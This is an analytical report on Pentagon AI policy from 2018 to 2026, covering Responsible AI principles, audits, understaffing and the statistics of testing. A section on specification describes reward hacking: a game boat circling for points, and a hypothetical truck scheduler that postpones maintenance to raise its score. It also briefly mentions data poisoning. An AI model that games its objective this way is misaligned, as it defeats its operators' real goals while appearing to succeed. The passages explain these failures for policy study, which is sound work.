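The phrase "AI safety" had almost disappeared by 2023. The Department of Defense used it once in that year's strategy, to recall that the 2018 strategy had stressed international leadership in military ethics and AI safety. "Safe" also appears once, in a remark that few people have the skills to customize "safe and reliable AI-enabled systems". "Assurance" and "justified confidence" each appear once, the first describing testing processes and the second the trust that engineers should earn from users. "Responsible AI" appears about seven times. It is at the top of a pyramid called the AI Hierarchy of Needs, with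 analytics below it and good-quality data at the base.

The new term, Responsible AI, is broader than the old one, and its definition includes speed. The Department of Defense described it as its approach to designing and using AI in line with its ethical principles "while delivering better, faster insights and improved mission outcomes". In 2018 a critic could treat safety and rapid adoption as separate goals and ask how much of each the Department wanted, which is harder when one term covers both.

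The 2023 strategy also omits most of the failures listed in 2018, including accidents, spoofing and unexpected behavior. It says teams should manage "emergent risks" as they try out early versions in the field, but doesn't explain what those risks might be. It still covers bias, and its data appendix includes a question about whether anyone could have "poisoned" a data set. On the page about risk management, the Department of Defense mostly discusses flexible funding, fast feedback from users, privacy, the theft of American technology and bias.

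Word counts can show which vocabulary officials preferred and where they put an idea in a document, but not how much they cared about safety or how much work they did on it. By 2023 the Department had a separate plan for Responsible AI and a revised directive on weapons, so a strategy about adoption did not need to repeat them. Counts can also overstate the attention given to safety. A search for "specification" finds several results in the data documents, but there the word refers to formats for exchanging data. The fall in mentions of "AI safety" supports only the conclusion that someone who read the 2023 strategy alone would learn that AI must be responsible but very little about how it goes wrong.

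### What researchers would have included

Researchers use "AI safety" to mean the study of why machine-learning systems behave in unintended ways and how to prevent it. CSET divides the field into robustness, specification, and assurance. Robustness is about whether a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. Specification is about whether its behavior matches what its designers intended. Assurance is about whether human operators can easily analyze and understand it. Because the Pentagon uses "assurance" for evidence and test procedures, "interpretability" is a clearer name here for CSET's third part. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) also uses "interpretability" in its map of the research literature.

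CSET's overview leaves out some practical problems, such as connecting AI to existing networks and training its operators. The 2018 summary is broader in this respect. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Department had good reason to include people and the connections between systems in its idea of safety.

In the table, the first three rows are the researchers' categories and the last two are matters that lie largely outside them.

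| | 2018 AI summary | Data texts of 2020 and 2021 | 2023 strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robustness** | Yes, as a research goal that includes resistance to spoofing | For data only, as quality and security | Indirectly, through testing for "different operational environments" |
| **Interpretability** | Yes, as "explainable AI" | For data only, as labels and context | Only by listing the ethical principles |
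| **Specification** | Partly, as "less unexpected behavior" | No | Only by listing the ethical principles |
| **Interacting systems** | Yes, as "emergent effects" | As systems that can exchange data | As unexplained "emergent risks" |
| **Operators** | Training and clear interfaces, for weapons | Data skills, and people as a source of error | Training and "intuitive interfaces" |

The 2018 summary covers interpretability well for its length. In it, the Department of Defense promised to keep funding "explainable AI", which would let users see the basis for a system's output and so "appropriately trust" it. Sometimes the appropriate level of trust is low, and an explanation of what Simpson's program based its output on might have warned an analyst not to believe it.

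Only the entry for specification is doubtful. Rudner and Toner define specification as the task of conveying to a machine-learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. Designers usually do this with an objective function, a formula for scoring the system's performance, and train the system to improve its score. Rudner and Toner distinguish between the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the formula they write), and the revealed specification (what the system does). In one experiment, designers wanted a boat in a video game to win a race, but the objective function rewarded points. The boat learned to circle in a harbor, repeatedly catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race.

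A military version could be quite ordinary. Imagine scheduling software for a fleet of 100 trucks, each due for a service that takes three days. Commanders want trucks that are ready when needed, and programmers turn this into a formula that counts how many truck-days are available over the next 30 days, out of 3,000. Servicing every truck now costs 300 truck-days. Postponing every service costs, say, only 60 in breakdowns. The scores for the first month are

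service now: 2,700 / 3,000 = 90 percent;

postpone: 2,940 / 3,000 = 98 percent.

The software therefore postpones. In the second month, 30 neglected trucks break down for 20 days each, which costs 600 truck-days, while a serviced fleet would have lost none. Over both months the results are

service now: 5,700 / 6,000 = 95 percent;

postpone: 5,340 / 6,000 = 89 percent.

This software would be pursuing the wrong goal even if it were robust in every climate, secure against intruders, accurate in predicting breakdowns and truthful in explaining its choice. A month-long test would still have recorded a success.

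The Department of Defense came near this problem when it asked for "less unexpected behavior" and when it cited the existing directive's requirement that weapons "function as anticipated". Both phrases describe a symptom of the problem. The truck scheduler's behavior becomes unexpected only in the second month, when somebody notices it, though validation might catch the fault sooner if testers looked past the 30 days. The 2020 ethical principles come closer, because the "governable" principle is about systems that fulfill their intended functions. Still, the public summary does not promise research on how to set a system's goals.

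The problem was fairly well known at the time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, covered "reward hacking", in which a system earns its score in a way that defeats the purpose. Sodhani (2018) summarized the paper for general readers in June 2018, the month Shanahan approved the AI Strategy, and called it one of the most important pieces on the subject.

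The omission has a fair defense. Rudner and Toner thought that specification problems were unlikely to cause major harm in simple, narrow applications, where people often detect them quickly. Project Maven used image recognition, which fits that description because "misclassify as few training images as possible" is close to what the designers want. The defense is weaker for software that plans or allocates, because it is harder to write a good formula for a complicated task. The 2018 summary already described future AI that would "generate and help commanders explore new options".

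More testing would have solved only part of the problem. Rudner and Toner found no widely applicable test that could ensure a system would behave as its designers intended. Researchers had some methods for conveying goals better, such as training a system on human demonstrations or on people's ratings of its behavior, but none was guaranteed to work. Rudner and Toner suggested that, in the meantime, policymakers ask of any proposed use what objective the system has and what perverse behavior that objective could reward. Before anyone wrote the truck scheduler's code, an experienced mechanic could probably have identified the perverse behavior its objective would reward.

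## How ethical principles became tasks, and how many were done

Since 2019, officials had been dealing with the ways AI fails separately, under the name of ethics, which is partly why the 2023 strategy could leave most of them out. They began with a list of values, turned it into policy, divided the policy into tasks, and wrote questions for project teams to answer. How much protection this gave depends on whether the values kept their meaning through these steps and whether people did the tasks.

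### Five principles

The list came from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Board, which could recommend principles but not impose them. The Board's *AI Principles*, the supporting document for its October 2019 recommendations, describes a year of consultation, with two public listening sessions, three meetings with groups of AI experts, dozens of interviews, and 13 meetings of a working group that included partner countries. The Department of Defense's February 2020 press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the length as 15 months, perhaps counting from the day the Board received its assignment.

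Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles, for combat and office work alike.

| Principle | What the Department committed itself to |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI |
| Equitable | The Department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
| Traceable | The relevant personnel understand the technology, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit |
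| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life |
| Governable | Systems do what their designers intend, and the Department can switch off those that don't |

The Department replaced the Board's "should" with the firmer "will". Its changes of substance weakened the principles in some ways and strengthened them in others. The Board wanted people to remain responsible for the outcomes of AI systems, but the Department dropped the word "outcomes". The Board also wanted to avoid bias that would harm people. The Department promised only to minimize bias, but did not limit that promise to harmful bias.

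The principles can also conflict. A large neural network may find more trucks than a simpler program whose reasoning an analyst can follow, so it is more reliable but less traceable. The Board expected such cases and wrote that some principles may override others, depending on the context. The Department adopted the five principles without ranking them, which left the choice to whoever ran the project. Project leaders also heard calls for speed, even in the announcement of the principles, where Esper said that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI".

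### "Reliable", from the principle to the project

The truck detector described earlier, which worked over dry ground but not over snow, illustrates how the "reliable" principle would apply to a project. Under the Board's version, testers would have checked the detector's safety, security and robustness within a well-defined "domain of use". The Department kept that limit but replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness".

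Under the adopted wording, a program manager could define the detector's use as finding trucks on dry ground in summer, test it only in those conditions, and fully meet the principle. This can be legitimate, because a unit that reads the stated use will know not to use the detector in winter. But the word "robustness" would have helped even within that narrow use, because testers would have had to vary the conditions. Parked trucks raise no dust, so a test with them might have shown that the detector was responding to dust. The word "effectiveness" is also useful because it directs testers to check whether the tool does the job, which a check against the specification can miss.

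Next, in a May 2021 memorandum on Responsible AI, Hicks set out six "foundational tenets", or priorities for applying the principles: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements, an "ecosystem" of partners, and the workforce. According to Perkins Coie, a law firm that summarized the memorandum for its clients, the director of the JAIC was to develop, assess and report on the work. Hicks addressed reliability mainly under warfighter trust, where she called for a testing framework that would include real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback.

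Monitoring added something that the principle had only implied, because it could catch the detector's failure over snow after the detector had passed its tests. Confidence measures are more doubtful, because the Air Force's target-recognition program was usually wrong while reporting high confidence. Such measures build the right amount of trust only if someone has checked them against results.

In the June 2022 Pathway, officials divided the tenets into 64 tasks, called "lines of effort", and assigned each to an office. That count comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO describes the arrangement as federated, in that the CDAO provides guidance and policy while the components carry out the work and find the people and resources for it. Central offices were responsible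 for the testing framework, but the service that wanted the truck detector would have to apply the framework to it, and that work would compete with everything else in the service's budget.

Project teams got their questions from two other documents. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, published its Responsible AI guidelines in November 2021, before the Pathway was ready. They cover planning, development and deployment. During planning, a team must define the task, choose a numerical measure of performance, and set a baseline for comparison. For the detector, the task might be to find trucks in drone video. The measure might be the share of trucks found, and the baseline might be the share that analysts find without help. The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, published in November 2023, combined questions from several such frameworks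 into one process covering a project's whole life.

The program manager has to answer whether anyone has shown that the system works for its stated use, and whether anyone will notice if it stops working. Suppose the answer to the first question is no, because the unit will deploy in winter and nobody has tested the detector over snow. The manager can ask for time to collect winter footage and retrain the detector, rewrite the stated use to exclude snow, or cancel the project. Each of these would hurt her standing with the people waiting for the tool. Her only other option is to record the gap and field the detector anyway.

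### Whether a "no" could stop a program

On the public record, nothing in this chain would have prevented her from doing that. The CDAO called the Toolkit "a voluntary process" in a statement that the Pentagon's inspector general quoted in a footnote. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's 2026 review, said the six tenets came in a memo and were "not a department instruction". She was speaking in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story that the Arizona station KJZZ carried. She added that people who build AI at the Pentagon understood the tenets to be important.

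The Defense Innovation Unit could refuse to pay for a project with bad answers because it held the contract. An operational test, a budget review, or a commander who refuses to use the product can also end a program. None of these powers comes from the ethical principles, so a reviewer who found only that a system violated the "reliable" principle would have to persuade someone who held one of these powers. The exception is weapons with autonomous functions that use AI, which the 2023 directive required to be consistent with the principles.

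The advantage of voluntary questions is that teams have less reason to hide problems. If a "no" could shut a project down, its team would have a strong motive to write "yes". A team that answers only for its own benefit can admit that it never tested its system over snow, and may then do so. This works best when the team has time and can ask an expert how to run the test, but the Pentagon had few such experts.

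### The claim that ethics speeds adoption

The program had little power to compel anyone, so it depended on an appeal to self-interest. According to GAO's summary of the Pathway, Responsible AI speeds adoption by fostering trust and accuracy, which overcome hesitation. The Defense Innovation Board had made much the same argument in 2019, when it listed trust inside the Department of Defense among its reasons for having principles. In the May 2021 memorandum, the Department expected a "trusted ecosystem" to build confidence among users, soldiers and the American public. The CDAO still writes on its website that "technology is useless without trust".

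If the claim is right, the conflict between speed and assurance largely disappears, because a manager in a hurry would want the safeguards anyway. The claim makes a good deal of sense, since officers who distrust a targeting aid may leave it switched off, and delivering it early would then achieve nothing.

Whether a particular safeguard speeds adoption depends on how much trust it buys and how long it takes. Suppose planners count use over *T* months, a check delays release by *w* months, *u*₀ units would use the tool without the check, and *u*₁ would use it after the check. The check increases total use if

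*u*₁ × (*T* − *w*) > *u*₀ × *T*, or in other words if *u*₁ / *u*₀ > *T* / (*T* − *w*).

Suppose 100 units could use a tool over 24 months, and checking it first would take 6 of those months. If 40 units would use the tool unchecked, total use is 40 × 24 = 960 unit-months. If 70 would use it because it had been checked, total use is 70 × 18 = 1,260 unit-months, and the safeguard has sped up adoption, as the Department predicted. The two totals are equal if about 53 units (40 × 24/18) use the checked tool.

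Now suppose that soldiers never see the check. Testers spend the six months checking the training data for tampering and find none. The screen looks the same as before, and 42 units use the tool, so total use falls to 42 × 18 = 756. The check may have been the most important one anybody ran, because poisoned data could have made the tool fail everywhere at once, but it was a waste if judged only by adoption.

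To break even, the same six-month check has to persuade about 44 units if the tool stays in use for 60 months, and 80 if a newer version replaces it after 12. So the claim is stronger for equipment that lasts for years than for constantly changing software, which the strategies called for more of.

People can also trust a system for bad reasons. An analyst who saw only the Air Force program's confidence rating would probably have adopted the program readily. A department that judged safeguards by their effect on adoption would have had no reason to correct the rating, since an accurate one would have reduced use. The Department's phrase "justified confidence" rules out such trust in principle, because confidence in a bad system isn't justified. By that standard, the purpose of a safeguard is to make trust accurate, which will sometimes slow adoption.

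There is little public evidence for the claim. None of these texts compares how widely soldiers adopted similar tools with and without the safeguards. Some recent evidence points the other way. GenAI.mil gained well over a million daily users while the office for Responsible AI had only a few staff. Those users may have already trusted the commercial models from using them at home, or they may have trusted the companies' own testing.

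In a survey of the Department's IT leaders in MeriTalk's *The Pentagon's Push From Lab to Operational AI*, 43 percent named "governance and compliance blockers" as a reason projects stall. This could mean that safeguards slow projects down. But only 27 percent of the organizations had an approved framework for governing AI, so some projects may have stalled because approving officials had no rule for what would be enough. In that case, clear standards would have made those projects faster. The survey records opinions, in a trade publication, and can't distinguish between the two explanations.

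Owen Daniels of CSET argues for responsible AI without promising that it speeds adoption. "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI," he said in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). On that view, the check for tampered data is justified because a tool with poisoned data doesn't work.

### Late rules and closed recommendations

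Czyz remarked that the tenets were only a memo. Under the usual twelve-month limit for memoranda, the Responsible AI policy should have moved into an issuance by May 2022. The natural place for it was in two texts on the CDAO, a directive to serve as its charter and an instruction on data and AI activities throughout the Department. The charter was due on 1 June 2022.

Both documents were still drafts in June 2024, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024). The evaluators interviewed officials and reviewed policies and correspondence from January 2023 to June 2024. Officials blamed the delay on how much coordination the charter needed across the Department and on a shortage of people to publish policy. Meanwhile, the CDAO and the Department's Chief Information Officer disagreed about what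 "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about which of them was in charge of it. The evaluators also found more than 60 documents that still named the four offices merged into the CDAO as their owners. The two drafts would have incorporated or cancelled six of those documents.

The inspector general found that a third text, the implementation plan for the 2023 strategy, was late. John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy chief for policy, disputed this. He replied that the office had emailed implementation guidance and was already following it, and that the guidance needed no further signature because Hicks's approval of the strategy covered it. He dated the email 12 March 2023, almost eight months before the strategy came out. GAO gives March 2024, which is more likely. The CDAO then supplied a final version, and the inspector general closed the related recommendation. Turner did concede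 that the inspector general had made "a credible claim" that the Department might not be getting the full benefits of AI.

The inspector general also described the harm as lost benefits and unclear roles. The evaluators did not ask whether a faulty system had got through because a rule was unfinished. They had planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI as well, which would have brought them closer to that question, but they narrowed the evaluation to strategy and policy once they saw the delays.

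The charter appeared in November 2024, 29 months after its deadline. It became outdated in August 2025, when the Department moved the CDAO from under the Deputy Secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who then had to revise the charter. A year later, officials were still coordinating the new charter and a companion document on responsibilities, and they expected to finish by April 2027.

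Those dates come from the status notes to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit with the same main title as the 2026 report. GAO reviewed nine of the Department's AI strategies and plans, including the 2018 strategy, and surveyed organizations across the Department. It found that the nine did not fully describe the resources AI would need or the risks of adopting it. GAO made seven recommendations, and the Department agreed with all of them. Six are now closed. The one still open is for the Department to define the roles and responsibilities of organizations that work together on AI. By the current estimate, the Department will finish this five years after GAO recommended it.

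GAO's first recommendation was that future strategies should have all the characteristics of a comprehensive one. GAO closed it because the 2023 strategy included the four principles of GAO's own accountability framework (data, governance, performance and monitoring), which it said "overlap with" those characteristics. This was generous, since the original complaint concerned resources and risk, and the 2023 strategy did not include estimates of the cost of adopting AI or the harm it might do. GAO closed another recommendation, on performance indicators, after the Department wrote that it would establish some and described a process for doing so.

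The two auditors also used different standards to judge whether the Department had defined its AI terms. GAO counted its recommendation on common AI terms as implemented because of a September 2023 CDAO memo that relied largely on other agencies' glossaries. Fourteen months later, the inspector general was still waiting for the CDAO to publish "key foundational AI terminology" in a formal issuance. A closed recommendation therefore shows that the Department produced a document that satisfied one auditor, but it is weaker evidence that project teams did anything differently.

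### Tasks, posts and answers

GAO's October 2026 report looks more closely at individual projects. A Senate committee's report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill prompted the audit, which ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the full text. GAO surveyed ten components, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The Department had counted 378 such uses of AI by February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3 percent of them, and GAO warned that the answers can't be generalized to the rest.

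By April 2026, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort (45 percent) were incomplete, according to the CDAO's own records. The other 35 had taken 46 months, and at the same pace the last would be finished around June 2029. That projection may be optimistic, since the completed tasks probably include many of the easier ones. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first tasks completed was for components to name someone to lead the work, which counts as much toward the total as a working test framework.

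The Responsible AI Division, the part of the CDAO that runs the program, had three people in February 2026. A 2023 memo had authorized ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. The Department had 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the division, compared with about 38 if every post were filled. These ratios exaggerate the burden because the components do most of the work themselves, though they also depend on the division for advice. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

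The Responsible AI Working Council, where components were supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. That is plausible for such a small office, and it means that work on generative AI displaced the council's work on other issues. Officials from four components said they had problems during the gap that they could have used help with. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the council could, for example, resolve differences in how parts of the Department interpret the same guidance.

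The table gives some of the survey answers, as Bot Mutiny, Military Times and KJZZ report them.

| Answer | Out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The component has set up an oversight body in its guidance, or taken steps to | 9 |
| The component has taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance | 7 |
| The team has identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| Sharing resources and best practices would help in applying the tenets | 6 |
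| The system's requirements are not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| The official doesn't know whether anyone will monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

Teams following the tenets are supposed to identify risks, so the six that had done so look worse in a headline than they should. The more worrying projects may be among the other four, if their teams hadn't looked for risks. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, as Czyz pointed out, and most teams had taken at least initial steps toward the tenets.

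The answer on requirements is harder to excuse, because engineers build and testers check what the requirements specify. A team that leaves reliability out of them may have no agreed standard to test against later. Some components also faced obstacles they couldn't remove alone. Bot Mutiny cites a Marine Corps response that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much military work takes place. It also cites an Air Force complaint that companies' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms. A program manager with such a model can't fully meet the "traceable" principle and will find it harder to test whether the model is "reliable".

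GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the division's need for staff. The Department agreed to both by email. It had done neither by 22 October, but the report was only eight days old. The Department's record on earlier promises is less encouraging. In a separate review of the AI workforce, GAO had asked for a timeline for identifying the people who do AI work. The Department partially agreed, planned to finish labeling the jobs by September 2026, and said it needed more money. GAO has now suggested that Congress order the Department to act on its older recommendations about the workforce and about who is responsible for what.

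Hegseth's January 2026 strategy changed the purpose of the program these people were to staff. It redefined Responsible AI to mean using models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The 2020 principles, the tenets and the unfinished tasks remain. One of the gaps is monitoring, which the three officials didn't know about. A truck detector that passed its tests in July can fail over snow for weeks before anyone notices, unless somebody is assigned to compare its output with what was on the ground.

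## Why testing could not easily keep pace

Monitoring a system in use matters partly because testing before release can prove less than the strategies implied. In its 2018 AI summary, the Department of Defense promised to "pioneer" new approaches to TEVV and expected the JAIC's first projects to use standardized testing processes that later projects could repeat. Its 2023 strategy promised to put test experts in the same feedback loop as developers and users. It called sound assurance processes "imperative for Responsible AI" and offered a clear path to wide adoption for tools that succeed in "rigorous testing". Neither strategy specified how many testers this would require or how much proof would be enough.

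The 2023 promise was the more practical one, because a tester who joins a project at the start can ask for winter footage before anyone trains the truck detector, instead of only being able to report at the end that it fails over snow. But with deployment in hours or days, the tester would have about that long to judge each version.

### Who tests, and who can stop a system

The best-known test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees tests more than it runs them. Congress created it in 1983. The Senate voted for it 91 to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of both Armed Services Committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The vote followed scandals over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, the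 president nominates the Director and the Senate confirms the choice. This process gives the Director some independence from the people who manage weapons programs. Still, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the office as the Secretary's "senior advisor" on such tests, and the Secretary can overrule its advice.

| Office | Its part in testing | Can it stop fielding? |
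|---|---|---|
| Program office, usually with the contractor | Runs developmental tests | Yes, by holding back its own product |
| The services' operational test organizations | Run tests with typical users | No, they report results |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Approves operational test plans for the programs it oversees; reports to the Secretary and Congress | Not alone, but a major weapon can't enter full production before the Director reports |
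| Developmental test office, under research and engineering | Writes guidance and advises programs | No |
| CDAO | Supplies methods and tools | Only for its own products |
| Officials who authorize software on a network | Review its security | Yes, on that network |
| The official who approves the program | Weighs all the results | Yes |

The legal barrier in the third row applies to major weapons programs, which Congress defines largely by cost. It would probably not apply to a truck detector that a unit buys as software under an existing contract. A network official would have to authorize the detector, but would mainly check whether it endangers the network, so a detector that misses trucks in the snow could still be approved.

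### What machine learning does to the usual method

Machine learning weakens each part of the method that testers developed on ships, aircraft and guns. In that method, engineers write down what the machine must do, testers choose conditions that span its expected use, the design stays fixed during the test, and the result holds for every copy.

The first difficulty is writing the requirement. A requirement for a truck engine can specify a load and a slope. For a truck detector, somebody has to decide whether a burned-out truck counts, how much of a truck must show from under a tree, and how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional truck found. People in a hurry may skip this work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that, according to officials who run Maven, the Department first funded the project without well-defined or documented requirements in order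 to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. The officials then found that they couldn't hold companies accountable for the weekly deliveries their development method needed, so the initial haste probably slowed the project somewhat later on.

Testers also can't cover the full range of inputs. CDAO's fact sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) says that complexity makes "testing all operating conditions impossible". Engineers can't test an engine under every condition either, but they can infer how it will perform between the conditions they test, since an engine that runs well at 0 and 40 degrees will nearly always run at 20. They have much less reason to assume this of a neural network, which may recognize a truck from two angles and miss it from an angle in between.

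The system also changes when it is retrained. Unlike replacing a carburetor, which does not normally affect the brakes, retraining adjusts many of the numbers inside a model at once, so teaching the detector about snow may also change how it handles sand.

Finally, results depend on the people who use the system. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 trucks and analysts follow up on 90 percent of its correct alerts, so they confirm 81 trucks. A new version finds 95 but raises many more false alarms, and the tired analysts now follow up on only 60 percent of the correct alerts. They confirm 57 trucks, fewer than before, even though the software finds more. CNAS (2025), the think tank where Scharre works, warned that technical measures may not correlate with operational performance. Only a test with real analysts would find the problem, and nobody can run such a test every few hours.

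Commercial methods are less useful for defense programs. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in a test engineers' journal, argues that many of the methods AI researchers have developed are inadequate for these programs because one organization builds the system and another tests it. A company's own testers can usually examine the training data and ask the programmers about an odd result, while government testers may receive only the finished product.

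### How many trials it takes

Even if the system never changed, showing that a serious failure is rare would take a lot of testing. Imagine a driverless supply truck that must stop when a person steps into its path. Testers stage this 20 times a day with a dummy. If the truck fails to stop with probability *p*, the chance that it stops *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as long as the trials are independent. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

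(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Days at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | about 30 | 1.5 |
| 1 percent | about 300 | 15 |
| 0.1 percent | about 3,000 | 150 |
| 0.01 percent | about 30,000 | 1,500 |

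One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 / *n*. A truck that fails once in 300 trials could therefore have a failure rate as high as 1.6 percent, and testers would need about 470 trials with no more than one failure to show a rate below 1 percent.

A failure rate of 0.1 percent, which five months of flawless tests would not have ruled out, is not especially safe either. If the Army runs 200 of these trucks and a person steps in front of each one once a day, that rate means one failure every five days on average.

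The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Three hundred trials on one dry road in daylight reveal little about how the truck performs in fog. Random sampling helps, but it can miss a rare condition. Suppose the truck never stops for anyone in snow at dusk, and that snow at dusk makes up one in a thousand of the situations from which testers draw at random. The probability that 300 trials would include no such situation is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. Missing the flaw may be tolerable in peacetime because snow at dusk is rare, but an enemy who has discovered it can wait for those conditions.

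If the programmers release a new version every two days, each version gets 40 trials, and 40 trials without a failure show only that its failure rate is below about 7.5 percent. After ten versions with no failures, testers have 400 trials and can say that the average failure rate across the ten was below 0.75 percent. But the newest version, which is the one driving the truck, may be much worse than that average.

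Regression tests are one of three common ways to reduce the burden. They replay a stored set of old cases to each new version to check that what used to work still does. A computer can replay thousands of recordings of people stepping into the road in minutes. This catches old faults that return, but not new ones that the recordings don't cover. The recordings also lose value as evidence if programmers train the truck on them, just as an exam does if students see it in advance. According to GAO, government-wide guidance calls for keeping data for independent evaluations out of the vendor's reach.

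Simulation can produce 30,000 encounters overnight, but the results are only as good as the simulator. If it models snow inaccurately, the truck will have learned to stop in snow that differs from real snow. Testers still need real trials to check the simulator, but perhaps a few hundred instead of 30,000.

Monitoring collects real cases quickly. The 200 trucks would meet 3,000 people in 15 days, while testers with a dummy would need 150 days to run as many cases. But monitoring exposes real people to any faults, so it suits faults that do little harm and is a poor way to discover more harmful ones.

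With all three, a team might reserve its long physical tests for large changes and approve small ones based on replays and simulation. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires telling large changes from small ones, which retraining makes difficult.

### What outside experts found

Between 2019 and 2023, several groups of outside experts examined whether the Pentagon could test AI systems. Congress ordered the first study, a 2019 assessment of the Defense Department's posture for AI by the RAND Corporation, a research organization. RAND interviewed officials, academics and people in industry, and concluded that methods for verifying and testing AI were far from able to ensure its performance and safety, especially where lives depend on it. The problem was partly scientific, since companies lacked such methods too.

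*Building Trust through Testing* (2020), a policy paper by Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz that makes no measurements, argues that the Department had to adapt a testing system designed for other kinds of technology by spending more on research into test methods and setting up a coordinating body in the Secretary's office.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Schmidt chaired, drew on hearings, consultations and staff research for its final report of March 2021. It urged the Department to adapt its TEVV policies and capabilities to AI, and wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards agency, to supply metrics and tools. In 2023, a committee of the National Academies reported on the same problem at the Air Force's request. After briefings from officials and outside experts, it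 found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended that a senior leader take charge of this testing.

These findings are all expert judgments. None of the groups counted how many faulty systems had passed a test or how many good ones a test had delayed. They also drew on many of the same officials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate measurements would be. But they had different sponsors, and RAND's finding about the state of the science fits what NIST officials told GAO years later, that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

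### New rules and fewer people

The operational test office issued its own rule for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, about six and a half years after the first AI strategy, and is binding on the department's components. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed two months later and offers advice on the earlier stage of testing.

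*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper, describes the manual. The manual divides testing into three stages: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, and the system in operation. Government test data must be independent of the contractor's training data, and program managers must have a way to detect and respond to changes in performance after deployment. These rules address several of the problems above.

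Less than six months after the manual took effect, the office that wrote it lost most of its civilian staff. Hegseth ordered the cut on 27 May 2025 in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, gave it seven days to notify the civilians it would not keep, and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered rapid deployment, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

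Counts of the Pentagon testing office's staff before the cut differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), on the GAO audit that followed, gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people, including 82 civilians. The civilian cut was therefore between 63 percent, measured by staff, and 76 percent, measured by positions.

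The office also shortened the list of programs it oversees, from 265 to 173, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren. The number of programs per civilian still rose from about 2.5 (106 civilians for 265 programs) to nearly 6 (30 for 173). The ratio is crude because it includes administrative staff and leaves out the military, but the officers who assess individual programs described the same change in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). They said they had received more programs, programs in fields they don't know, or both. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor's work stopped.

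GAO based these findings on staffing records, documents and interviews between January and June 2026. The officers it quotes have an interest in a larger office, and GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It has not shown that a defective weapon got through testing, though such evidence would take more than a year to emerge. The audit covers weapons of every kind, so it can't show how much AI testing in particular suffered.

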